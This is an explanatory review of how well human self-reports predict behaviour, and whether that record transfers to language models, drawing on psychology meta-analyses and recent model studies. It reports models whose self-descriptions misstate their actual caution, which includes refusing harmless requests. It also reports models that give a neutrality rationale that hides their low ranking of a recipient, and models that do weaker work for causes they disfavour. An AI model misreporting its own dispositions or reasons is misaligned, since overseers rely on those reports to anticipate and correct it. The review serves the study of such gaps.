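# Differences between human and language-model self-report as forecasts of behavior

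## How well do people's self-reports forecast their behavior, and when can that record be applied to a model?

A self-report is a statement people or models make about their own traits, preferences, reasons, or what they would do in some situation. Psychologists have relied on self-reports for about a century, because asking people is much easier than following them around, and for almost as long they have compared the answers with behavior. A self-report used to predict behavior is a forecast, and the measured accuracy of people's forecasts about themselves is the human base rate. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer questions about themselves. A model asked whether it would hide a mistake from its user will usually give a fluent reply. Anyone deciding how far to trust that reply needs a starting estimate, and the human base rate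 has decades of data behind it. But people are very different from models, and whether their base rate applies to models depends on why people's forecasts fail.

### Attitudes, traits and intentions

In 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported the most famous case of self-reports failing to predict behavior. He had travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of open prejudice against Asians, and noted how hotels and restaurants received them. Only one of the 251 establishments turned them away. Six months after the visits, he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

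LaPiere's study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dillehay pointed out in 1973 that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple (recounted in Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021, *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*). Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, add that readers have commonly misread LaPiere, and that the gap he found was between people's real tendency to act and what a questionnaire picks up. The hosts also behaved better than their letters said they would, while most people worry about self-reports that promise better behavior than follows.

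In 1937, Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester, then let the same students score their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between their stated attitudes and how much they cheated. By the late 1960s, researchers had published at least 45 studies comparing stated attitudes with observed behavior. Wicker reviewed these studies in 1969 and reported that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often "near zero". A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so a correlation of .30 accounts for 9% of the variation in behavior. Wicker came close to recommending that psychologists abandon the concept of attitudes. Kelman objected in 1974 that Wicker had relied on experiments and neglected surveys, where the link was much stronger.

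Later reviewers, with more studies and better methods of pooling them, found higher correlations between attitudes and behavior. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, found a mean correlation of .38 across 88 studies. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, reports .41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure, with the correlation weakening as pressure and difficulty rose. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses covering 426 studies and got .30. They also give about .30 for the classic reviews, including Kraus's, although Kraus himself reported .38. These estimates range from .30 to about .40.

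Much of the remaining variation comes from how closely the question matches the behavior. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and behaviors by four elements (target, action, context and time) and concluded that the two are strongly related only when at least the target and action match. Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked the same women increasingly specific questions and compared their answers with their use of the contraceptive pill over two years. Attitude toward birth control in general correlated .08 with use, attitude toward the pill .32, attitude toward using the pill .53, and attitude toward using it during the next two years .57.

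The same reasoning explains why broad personality traits predict single acts so poorly. A trait such as conscientiousness is a tendency across many situations, while any one act also depends on mood, company, opportunity and chance. Mischel, in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), put the usual correlation between questionnaire traits and outside criteria at .20 to .30. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite him for the somewhat harsher statement that trait–behavior correlations rarely exceed about .20. The trait does better at predicting an average over many acts, because the accidents of each occasion cancel out. If a trait correlates *r* with each single act, and the acts correlate ρ with one another, its correlation with the average of *k* acts is

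$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With illustrative values of *r* = .20, ρ = .10 and *k* = 25, this comes to .54. A weak correlation with single acts is therefore compatible with a real and useful disposition, though it is still a poor basis for predicting what someone will do on a particular occasion.

Intentions are more specific than traits, and they forecast behavior better. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, reviewed 185 tests of Ajzen's theory that attitude, social pressure and a sense of control over the act together form an intention, which leads to the act. Across the 48 tests that reported the correlation between intention and behavior, it was .47, accounting for 22% of the variation in behavior. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite a pooled correlation of .53 from 422 studies, while Conner and Norman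 give .42 from 465. The wording of the question also matters a little. In Armitage and Conner's comparison, "I want to" forecast behavior worse than "I intend to" or "I will", although only three tests had measured wanting.

In these reviews, "behavior" often means behavior as the same people later described it. Armitage and Conner found that intention and perceived control together correlated .55 with self-reported behavior and .44 with behavior that researchers observed or took from records. Kraus also lists self-reported behavior among the methods associated with higher correlations. In a study of tax evasion, Hessing, Elffers and Weigel (1988) found that attitudes correlated with the evasion people admitted to but not with the evasion shown in official documents. Misreporting may not explain all of the difference, since a later self-report usually repeats the wording of the earlier question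 and an objective measure cannot. Even so, a researcher who observes a model's actions directly should compare the results with the lower figure, .44.

Past behavior also matters, because it is the main rival to self-report as a forecast. When Conner and Norman looked at studies that controlled for past behavior, the correlation with future behavior fell from .42 to .22 for intentions and from .30 to .14 for attitudes. (These lower values may be too low, because measures of past and future behavior usually share a method.) Self-reports therefore add something to what past behavior predicts, but perhaps half as much as the correlations without that control imply. The same applies to someone who already has a log of a system's behavior and is considering its self-report.

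Experiments also show that strengthening people's intentions changes their behavior, though by less. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. Most of the gap between intention and behavior comes from people who intend to act and don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". Jackson (2023), in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity*, reports a meta-analysis that put the gap for exercise at 47.6%, with very few people exercising who had not intended to. Sheeran and Webb describe some of the obstacles, including temptation, habit, anxiety, fatigue, and forgetting. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants forgot their intention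 after a delay of five seconds, and 24% did when their attention was divided. Intentions predict behavior much better when they are stable. Conner and Godin (2007) found a correlation of .60 with behavior among people with stable intentions and .27 among people with unstable ones.

### Invented reasons and flattering predictions

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often do not know why they think what they do, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right, and only 12% picked the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when the researchers suggested it. They gave other reasons, and presumably meant them. Psychologists call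 a sincere but invented explanation like this a confabulation.

The more important result in the same paper comes from Nisbett's work with Bellows, which compared self-reports with outsiders' guesses. Students read a job applicant's file and then reported how far details such as her looks, or whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, had swayed their judgment. The details varied between versions of the file. A separate group, who had not read the file, guessed how far such details would sway a person. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. For most of the judgments, neither group's answers matched the details' actual influence, which the researchers measured by comparing students who had read different versions. Both groups were right about judgments of the applicant's intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades count. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain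 their own behavior with the same theories their culture supplies for explaining anyone's. A self-report based on a true theory is true, but it does not draw on privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

Smith and Miller challenged this conclusion in 1978, objecting that each participant saw only one version of the materials and so could not have noticed a difference that existed only between groups. The conclusion is also about the reasons people give for their behavior, not their forecasts of it. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Confabulation makes a forecast less accurate mainly when the speaker infers the forecast from a theory about their own behavior ("I chose it for the fabric, so next time I will go for the fabric again").

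Johansson, Hall, Sikström and Olsson (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the swapped-in face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a 2014 follow-up, participants who had accepted a swap tended to prefer the swapped-in face when they chose again later. An invented reason can therefore become a correct forecast, because the speaker goes on to act on it.

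People also mispredict their own behavior because they flatter themselves. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning asked Cornell students a few weeks before a charity daffodil sale whether they would buy at least one flower. 83% said they would, and they expected 56% of their peers to do so, but only 43% bought one. In another study, participants predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53. People were much better at predicting strangers than themselves. Epley and Dunning attribute this partly to people using base rates, or information about how others have behaved, to predict others but being unwilling to use them to predict themselves.

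Self-predictions still have some value as forecasts. In a later paper (2006), Epley and Dunning separated bias, the average distance between prediction and reality, from discrimination, the correlation between the two. Self-predictions had more bias than predictions about others, but better discrimination. The students who expected to be generous were generally too optimistic, yet they tended to be more generous than the students who expected less of themselves. A correlation such as .47 measures only discrimination, so it does not reflect an error that everybody shares.

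### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and books, in a stage called pretraining. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including text in which people describe themselves, and fiction and commentary in which robots and AI systems describe themselves. At this stage, it has no settled character.

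Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the network on sample conversations that show the replies they want. They then have it produce its own replies, score these using human raters, other models or automatic checks such as whether a program runs, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Much of the scoring concerns useful work, but some concerns how the assistant talks about itself, including whether it claims to have feelings, how modest it is about its abilities and what values it says it holds. The way a model usually describes itself is therefore partly something its developers chose, or at least rewarded.

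A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. The network receives a text containing the developer's or operator's instructions and the conversation so far. It outputs probabilities for the next token, a program picks one partly at random, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. The text contains everything the model has available about the current conversation, and nothing carries over to the next one without an added memory system. The instructions can also assign a persona, a character in which the model speaks and acts, such as a cheerful sales agent or a villain in a story. To take an action, such as sending an email or editing a file, the model writes text that other software carries out. It therefore produces both its conduct and its statements about that conduct through the same token-by-token process.

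### When a borrowed base rate transfers

An insurer who knows how often 40-year-old drivers crash can use that rate for a new 40-year-old driver because such drivers crash for roughly the same reasons. The rate would be a poor guide to trains. They might crash equally often, but they crash for other reasons, so a change in the weather or the speed limit would affect them differently. The human base rate for self-reports is an average over the causes of human error, weighted by how common each cause is. It applies to a language model to the extent that the model's forecasts fail from the same causes in similar proportions. A matching error rate is not enough, since it could come from a different mix of causes and stop matching when conditions change.

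One reason forecasts fail is that the speaker does not know the answer. This was true of the stocking shoppers and the people who defended the wrong photograph, and it is true of anyone who has to guess about a situation they have never faced. A model could fail in the same way. Nothing in pretraining requires the network to represent its own tendencies accurately, and it can assemble a plausible reply from the plentiful text about how people and fictional machines behave.

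People sometimes misreport what they know about themselves. The taxpayers who concealed their evasion, for example, presumably knew about it. Outright lying is the extreme case. More commonly, people give socially desirable answers, though the size of this tendency in this literature is uncertain. In Beck and Ajzen's (1991) study of dishonest acts, a scale measuring the tendency accounted for 5% of the variation in intentions, and Armitage and Conner found few effects of it in their own work. People adjust their answers for reasons such as shame, politeness and fear of punishment. Whether or not a model has anything like those motives, training that rewards agreeable self-descriptions could produce a similar gap between the information in the network and the answer it gives.

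Self-reports can also fail as forecasts because behavior changes with the situation. A speaker may accurately describe what they would do in the situation they imagine when asked, but then act in a different one. The social pressure and difficulty in the meta-analysis of 797 studies can change behavior in this way, as can temptation, hunger and poor sleep. The situational influences on people and models overlap only in part. A model does not get tired or hungry, but it can lose track of an instruction in a very long text, somewhat like forgetting, and its output can shift with details of wording that a person would hardly notice.

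The three causes can overlap. Epley and Dunning's students were probably sincere, which suggests that they did not know how they would act, including how the situation would affect them. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because each calls for a different remedy. Greater candor will not improve a forecast if the speaker lacks the information, and even a speaker with good self-knowledge may forecast wrongly if the question omits the feature of the situation that will decide the outcome.

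Human correlations are also hard to apply to a single model because they mostly compare people with one another. A value of .47 means that people with stronger intentions act more often than people with weaker ones, and a single model has no population of individuals to compare. Kocielnik and colleagues, who used the human correlations of .20 for traits and .47 for intentions as benchmarks for 11 language models, created variation by changing each model's randomness settings, random seeds and instructions. This gave about 54 observations for each model and task. The method is sensible, but a correlation across 54 settings of one model measures something somewhat different from a correlation across several hundred people. Equal values would not show that a model's self-reports predict its behavior as well as a person's do.

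### From a statement to a probability

Correlations are awkward when the question is what to believe after one particular statement. For that purpose the natural measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the statement is when the conduct will follow than when it will not. Let *S* be the statement and *C* the conduct. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

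$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The left side is the odds of the conduct after hearing the statement, and the right side is the odds before hearing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the statement carries no information about the conduct. A ratio below 1 means the statement is evidence against the conduct it describes.

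In this example with invented numbers, an engineer asks a coding assistant whether it would tell her if it could not get her program to work. Judging by earlier systems on similar jobs, she thinks there is a 60% chance that it would, so her prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose that 80% of assistants that admit failure say beforehand that they would, and that 40% of assistants that do not admit failure say the same. The likelihood ratio for a yes is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so a yes raises her odds to 3 and her probability from 60% to 75%. If the assistant had replied that it might not tell her, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.6, or one third, and her probability would have fallen to 33%. A ratio of 2 is useful, but it would not justify skipping a test of the assistant's work. She also cannot ask twenty times and multiply by 2 for each yes, because one model's answers to the same question are far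 from independent.

Human self-reports have a likelihood ratio of about 2. If half of all people make the statement and half of all people later act, a correlation of *r* corresponds to a likelihood ratio of (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). Real studies rarely split so evenly, and many use graded scales, so the last column below is only a rough conversion.

| Forecast from | Source | Correlation with behavior | Approximate likelihood ratio |
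|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait, single act | Kocielnik and colleagues, citing Mischel | .20 at most, usually | 1.5 |
| Attitude | Conner and Norman | .30 | 1.9 |
| Attitude | Kraus | .38 | 2.2 |
| Intention | Conner and Norman | .42 | 2.4 |
| Intention | Armitage and Conner | .47 | 2.8 |
| Intention | Sheeran and Webb | .53 | 3.3 |

The even split hides how much a statement's predictive value depends on whether it is flattering, which matters for models. In the daffodil sale, 83% said yes and 43% bought. If the two percentages are treated as describing one group, a yes would be most predictive if every buyer had said yes. Even then, 40 of the 57 non-buyers in each hundred people would also have said yes, so the likelihood ratio of a yes is at most about 1.4. A no would be conclusive in that case, because nobody who said no would have bought. When nearly everyone gives the flattering answer,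 it is weak evidence of what they will do, and the unflattering answer is more informative. Much the same may be true of language models that have all learned to say they are honest.

Someone who applied the human figures to a model, assuming a ratio of 2, would trust the model too little if its statements forecast its behavior better than people's statements forecast theirs, and too much if they forecast it worse. A model's answer about a specific act should be compared with the figures for intentions, and its score on a personality questionnaire with the .20 for traits. Several features of language models could make their self-reports better or worse forecasts than people's: the same network produces both the statement and the action, the answer may describe AI assistants in general, training shapes what the model says about itself, the model does not remember earlier conversations, it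 can speak as many characters, and researchers can inspect its workings.

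## How closely do models' actions follow what they say about themselves?

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups compared language models' self-reports with their behavior and found correlations ranging from about zero to .98. The low correlations come mostly from personality questionnaires, while the high ones come from asking a model which of two things it prefers and then having it choose between the same two in a slightly different setting.

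### Questionnaires

The simplest design is copied from research on people. Researchers give a model a personality questionnaire and a set of laboratory tasks, then check whether the scores correlate. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Personality Illusion* with 12 post-trained models, from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered a self-regulation questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

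The model then did text versions of five tasks. In a card game that measured risk-taking, it decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would earn points and others would lose them. A word-association task measured stereotyping. Two tasks measured honesty. One compared the model's confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy, and the other compared that confidence with its confidence when it reviewed the same answers. The last task measured sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user's opinion. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with the opposite opinion from a user.

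Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The 24% is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because Han and colleagues ran each model only 27 times per task, varying its instructions and its randomness setting. With 27 runs of one model, a true correlation of .20, about the highest usually found for human traits, would reach significance only about one time in six. But nearly all of those significant results would have the right sign, so the small number of runs is a weaker explanation for the 52%.

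The 52% measures whether human patterns carry over to models, but a forecaster could also use patterns that differ from the human ones if they were reliable. If a model were reliably less sycophantic whenever it rated itself more agreeable, the rating would be useful to anyone who knew the relationship was reversed. Han and colleagues found few reliable patterns of this kind either, and the direction of the relationships changed between tasks and model families. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64%, GPT-4o at 68% and the largest Qwen model at 82%, compared with 43–50% for small Llama and Qwen models. Only the largest Qwen model's result was statistically distinguishable from chance. The study left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and all 12 models it tested are now old, so current ones might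 do better on the same test.

Han and colleagues also gave the models a persona prompt describing them as agreeable. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply enough to identify which runs had included the prompt (a coefficient of 3.95 in a logistic regression, *p* < .001). Sycophancy barely changed (0.03, *p* = .67), though the result varied with the persona's wording, and at least one wording had a small but significant effect. A persona high in self-regulation likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but barely changed risk-taking. This is better evidence than the correlations because the experimenters changed the self-reports deliberately rather than relying on variation between runs. However, the sycophancy task tested only whether models gave way on a moral dilemma, which is a small part of agreeableness. The persona may have made the models' tone more agreeable, which the task did not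 score.

The Big Five may also be the wrong traits to ask a model about, since psychologists derived them from people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about things that assistants visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then found five groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together across models, and turned them into scales for responsiveness, deference, guardedness (refusing and being cautious), boldness and verbosity.

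To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. The people and the judges agreed fairly well about which of the tested models were, for example, more guarded or bolder (mean correlation .51). The tested models' self-reports had an average correlation of .09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

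| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Judge models and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |

Contreras calculated how much noise in the human ratings could lower these correlations. If a set of ratings has reliability *R* (the correlation expected between it and a second set collected the same way), its correlation with anything else cannot be expected to exceed √*R*. The human ratings had reliabilities of .31 to .62, so the ceilings are .55 to .78, far above most of the self-report correlations. People rated guardedness the most reliably of the five, so the models did differ in how cautious they were, but their self-reports did not track the differences. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average and Claude Opus 4.6 as far less,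 but raters put Llama well above average and Claude slightly above.

Verbosity did better, at 71% of its ceiling. It is the easiest of the five traits to see and probably the least flattering or embarrassing. People's self-ratings also agree best with other people's ratings of them on traits of that kind. But with only 25 models, the interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of that size. Self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly with how many words a model wrote (.12) and somewhat more strongly with how often it offered further, unrequested help (.35).

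Twenty requests are a small sample of an assistant's work, and weak correlations could partly reflect requests that gave the models little chance to show the behavior. The questionnaire's format also mattered. Contreras wrote both agree/disagree statements and multiple-choice scenarios on the same themes, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (−.07). The .09 correlation with behavior comes from the agree/disagree statements, so it may partly reflect how models fill in surveys, and a different form of self-report could predict behavior better or worse.

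The usual correlation between a person's trait score and a single act is .20, but Contreras averaged a median of 37 human ratings for each model. Traits predict averages better than single acts, so a person's questionnaire score should correlate with a comparable average at well above .20. On this evidence, a model's answers about its general character predict its behavior less well than a person's do, although the comparison has another complication, discussed below.

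### Preferences, advice and effort

Other researchers have compared models' stated preferences (what they say they prefer) with their revealed preferences (what their choices show they prefer). *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured both in five models. The researchers showed each model every possible pair from a list of 72 potential donation recipients, asked which it preferred, and ranked the recipients from its answers. In separate conversations, they asked the same model which of two recipients a user should give money to. The rank correlation between preference and advice was between .94 and .98 in all five models. When the researchers instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation with stated preference was between .80 and .91.

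These correlations are very high, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The request for advice also told the model that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues acknowledge may have allowed it to answer with its own preference. The models' refusals are more interesting. The models often declined to give advice, and they declined more often when the recipients ranked low in their preferences (correlations of .57 to .83). In refusals over favored recipients, three of the models said 96–99% of the time that the choice was a personal decision for the user. Over the least favored recipients, they said this 51–61% of the time and cited a need to stay neutral 27–30% of the time. When a model cites neutrality mainly for recipients it ranks low, its stated reason leaves out that low ranking, much like the reasons the stocking shoppers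 gave.

Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models' preferences affected how well they worked. The models answered yes/no questions about short passages after being told that correct answers would help a user win money for one of the 72 recipients. Two models were more accurate when a favored recipient stood to gain, with correlations of .55 and .64. One tended to be less accurate for favored recipients, and two showed no significant relationship. The model with the correlation of .64 differed only slightly in accuracy, answering 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least favored recipients and 89.5% for its most favored. A rank correlation can be high even when the differences are tiny, because it depends only on their order. On longer tasks, in which the models used software tools to find information or break into practice computer systems, the researchers found no effect,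 but they tested only ten recipients per model and say they could have missed a small effect.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested for an effect on effort more thoroughly. Seven models made repeated choices between outcomes such as saving the lives of 1,000 people from one country or from another, saving animals of different species, or passing different policies. A ranking fitted to part of each model's choices predicted the rest with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and system failure reports, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The researchers paired entries that differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three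 judge models, which did not see the outcomes, picked the better entry. Over 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

Both results convert roughly into likelihood ratios. If the two options in a pair are equally likely to begin with, a ranking that predicts the choice 94.4% of the time gives a ratio of .944/.056, or about 17. The same ranking predicts which entry will be better 51.2% of the time, which gives a ratio of .512/.488, or about 1.05. A ratio of 1 would mean the ranking provided no information.

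The models could have written better, so a limit on their ability does not explain the near-zero effect. When Zhou and Ackerman added a passage urging the model to perform well, the entry written with it won 76.8% of comparisons. Calling the model a "world-class" essayist or translator instead of a "skilled" one gave a win rate of 61.2%. Bigger gaps in preference did not increase the effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Judge models can share blind spots with the models they judge. In Contreras's data, self-rated responsiveness correlated .53 with the judges' ratings and only .18 with people's. But Zhou and Ackerman's text measurements, which needed no judge, agree with the verdicts. Urging lengthened the failure reports by about 66 words on average, and a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two.

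This result supports only a limited conclusion. The preference questions were about outcomes and did not mention effort, so no model had forecast that it would write a better essay for a cause it ranked highly. The researchers inferred this from how preferences are supposed to work in people, and they did not run the competition on people to test it. Psychologists would expect a weak relationship when the question matches the act so loosely, like the one Davidson and Jaccard found when they asked about birth control in general. The models' results also weaken as the match gets looser, from nearly identical questions (.94 to .98) to refusals (.57 to .83) to the quality of work (about zero). Kocielnik and colleagues also found higher correlations when they asked models specific questions about their intentions in the same conversation as the task.

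Post-training may widen the gap further. Developers reward a model for doing the task well no matter who benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this pressure could outweigh the effect of a preference. In humans, too, attitudes predict behavior less well as social pressure rises. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse entries when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no outcome attached. The researchers expected developers to have trained the models against these harmful causes, and they had already removed outright refusals from the data. A consequence in the prompt can therefore change the quality of a model's work, but the preferences that emerged from the choice questions apparently had no such effect.

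### Choosing tasks, and choosing to decline them

Anthropic's system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes a comparison of the model's stated task preferences with its choices. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, made the comparison while assessing the model's possible welfare through 259 interviews and automated tests on two preliminary versions. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these reports only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

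In its own tests, reported in the same system card, Anthropic asked the model to compare tasks in pairs, and concluded from its answers that it prefers open-ended problems that cross disciplines and "disprefers simple, well-scoped tasks". The model gave much the same account when asked to explain its choices. Since the two kinds of evidence agreed, someone who had seen only these results would have expected the model to pick the complex tasks in Eleos's test. The comparison is limited because the system card gives no correlation for Eleos's "weakly" and the two tests may have used different tasks. But the forecast did poorly even though asking "What would you prefer to do?" and then offering a choice of what to do closely matches question to act by the standards of the human research.

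Eleos's assessment also includes a case in which the model's self-report matched its behavior. In interviews, the model said it would do certain tasks only reluctantly, and one version named "corporate positivity-speak", the relentlessly upbeat style of some company announcements, without prompting. When Eleos instructed the model to write such material, it complied without protest. When Eleos told it that the user did not care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but not other mundane ones. The reluctance appeared only after the pressure to comply was removed, so the report would have looked wrong in a test that used only direct instructions. This result fits the idea that training for helpfulness masks some preferences, although it concerns one model and one kind of task.

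### What happens when a model may answer "it depends"

Most tests of preference make the model pick one of two options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that changing this requirement changed the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from documents published by AI developers. They measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values mattered more. To measure revealed preferences, they had each model choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas where values conflicted, then ranked the values by how often the model's choices favored them. They then calculated the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings.

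When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and built the stated ranking only from comparisons in which the model still picked a side. The correlations rose markedly; for Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest models, the correlation went from about .2 to about .7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to about zero or below.

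A model forced to choose between privacy and creativity in the abstract will name one, even if slight changes in wording would flip the answer. Such answers predict little, so dropping them improves the forecasts by leaving only the comparisons in which the model clearly leans one way. People's stable intentions also forecast behavior much better than their unstable ones. However, the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, depending on the model, so the better forecasts cover only part of what someone might want to know.

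The fall is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and the researchers calculated the ranking from the few choices that remained. A correlation of zero may mean only that there were too few choices to correlate. Whether it is more realistic to allow neutral answers or force a choice depends on the model's job. A chat assistant asked about a dilemma can usually say that it depends, but a model that controls software often has to either send the email or not, so the forced choice is closer to its situation. Even the "revealed" preferences in this study are choices about what to do in a story, because the dilemmas were written questions.

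Mahajan and colleagues also inserted each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If the gap existed only because the instructions had lacked the ranking, this should have closed it. A few small models improved modestly, but many other models got worse, including all the Claude models in the study.

### Correlations over people, models and situations

Contreras's .09, Slama's .98 and the human .47 for intentions are not directly comparable, because a correlation depends on what varies in the data, and different things varied in these studies. The three figures therefore don't show whether models' actions follow their self-reports more or less closely than people's do.

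| Study | What varies | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human study | People, each reporting on the same act | .47 for intentions, about .20 for traits |
| Han and colleagues | Instructions and randomness, within one model | 52% of significant links in the human direction |
| Contreras | 25 models | .09 on average |
| Slama and colleagues | 72 recipients, within one model | .94 to .98 for advice, −.24 to .64 for accuracy |
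| Zhou and Ackerman | Pairs of outcomes, within one model | 94.4% of choices, 51.2% of quality comparisons |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 16 values, within one model | From about .2 to about .7 for one model, depending on the format |

Han's design is the least like the human one. It varies only the instructions and the randomness of one model, so it measures whether small changes in the self-report match small changes in the behavior. A well-trained model may have little real variation of that sort, and Han and colleagues found that post-training cut the variability of self-reported traits by 40–45%. If a model says in all 27 runs that it would admit a mistake, and then does so every time, its forecast is always right, but the correlation is undefined because neither the statement nor the behavior varied. If one odd setting makes it say no and it admits its mistakes anyway, the correlation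 is still undefined, although the forecast is right in 26 of the 27 runs.

Contreras's design is closer to the human one, with models in the place of people. Here the difficulty is that models may resemble one another more than people do, since their developers train them on similar text and toward similar ideas of a good assistant. A narrow range lowers a correlation even if the self-reports are as accurate as before. If *r* is the correlation in a varied group and *u* is the spread of self-reports in a narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the varied one, the correlation in the narrower group is

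$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

provided that the relationship is a straight line and the errors stay the same size. With half the spread, a correlation of .47 falls to .26, and .20 falls to .10. So the human figure for traits, in a group half as varied, would look almost exactly like Contreras's .09. Nobody knows the right value of *u*, because there is no common scale on which people and models have both rated their guardedness.

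Eleos's result may show the same effect inside a single model. Eleos found that the model's reports only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the model ranked requests to harass, sabotage or hack at the bottom, and it would presumably decline most of them too. Including such tasks in Eleos's comparison would probably have raised the correlation a good deal without making the model's reports about poems and spreadsheets any more useful.

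A correlation across models also doesn't measure how accurately models describe behavior they all share. If every assistant says it would refuse to help with a bombing, and every assistant does refuse, the statements are accurate but add nothing to the correlation. Much of what models accurately report about themselves may be shared in this way, since in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of AI agents in general predicted a model's behavior as well as its description of itself did.

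Studies that compare items within one model have the opposite problem, because their correlations can easily come out high. A person's ranking of 72 foods would probably correlate with their restaurant orders at above .47, since most people's likes and dislikes vary widely across such a list. Slama's .94 to .98 should be compared with human correlations of that kind, calculated separately for each person, which the standard human base rates do not include. A high correlation across recipients also does not show whether a model that promises to report its errors will do so more often than one that does not promise this.

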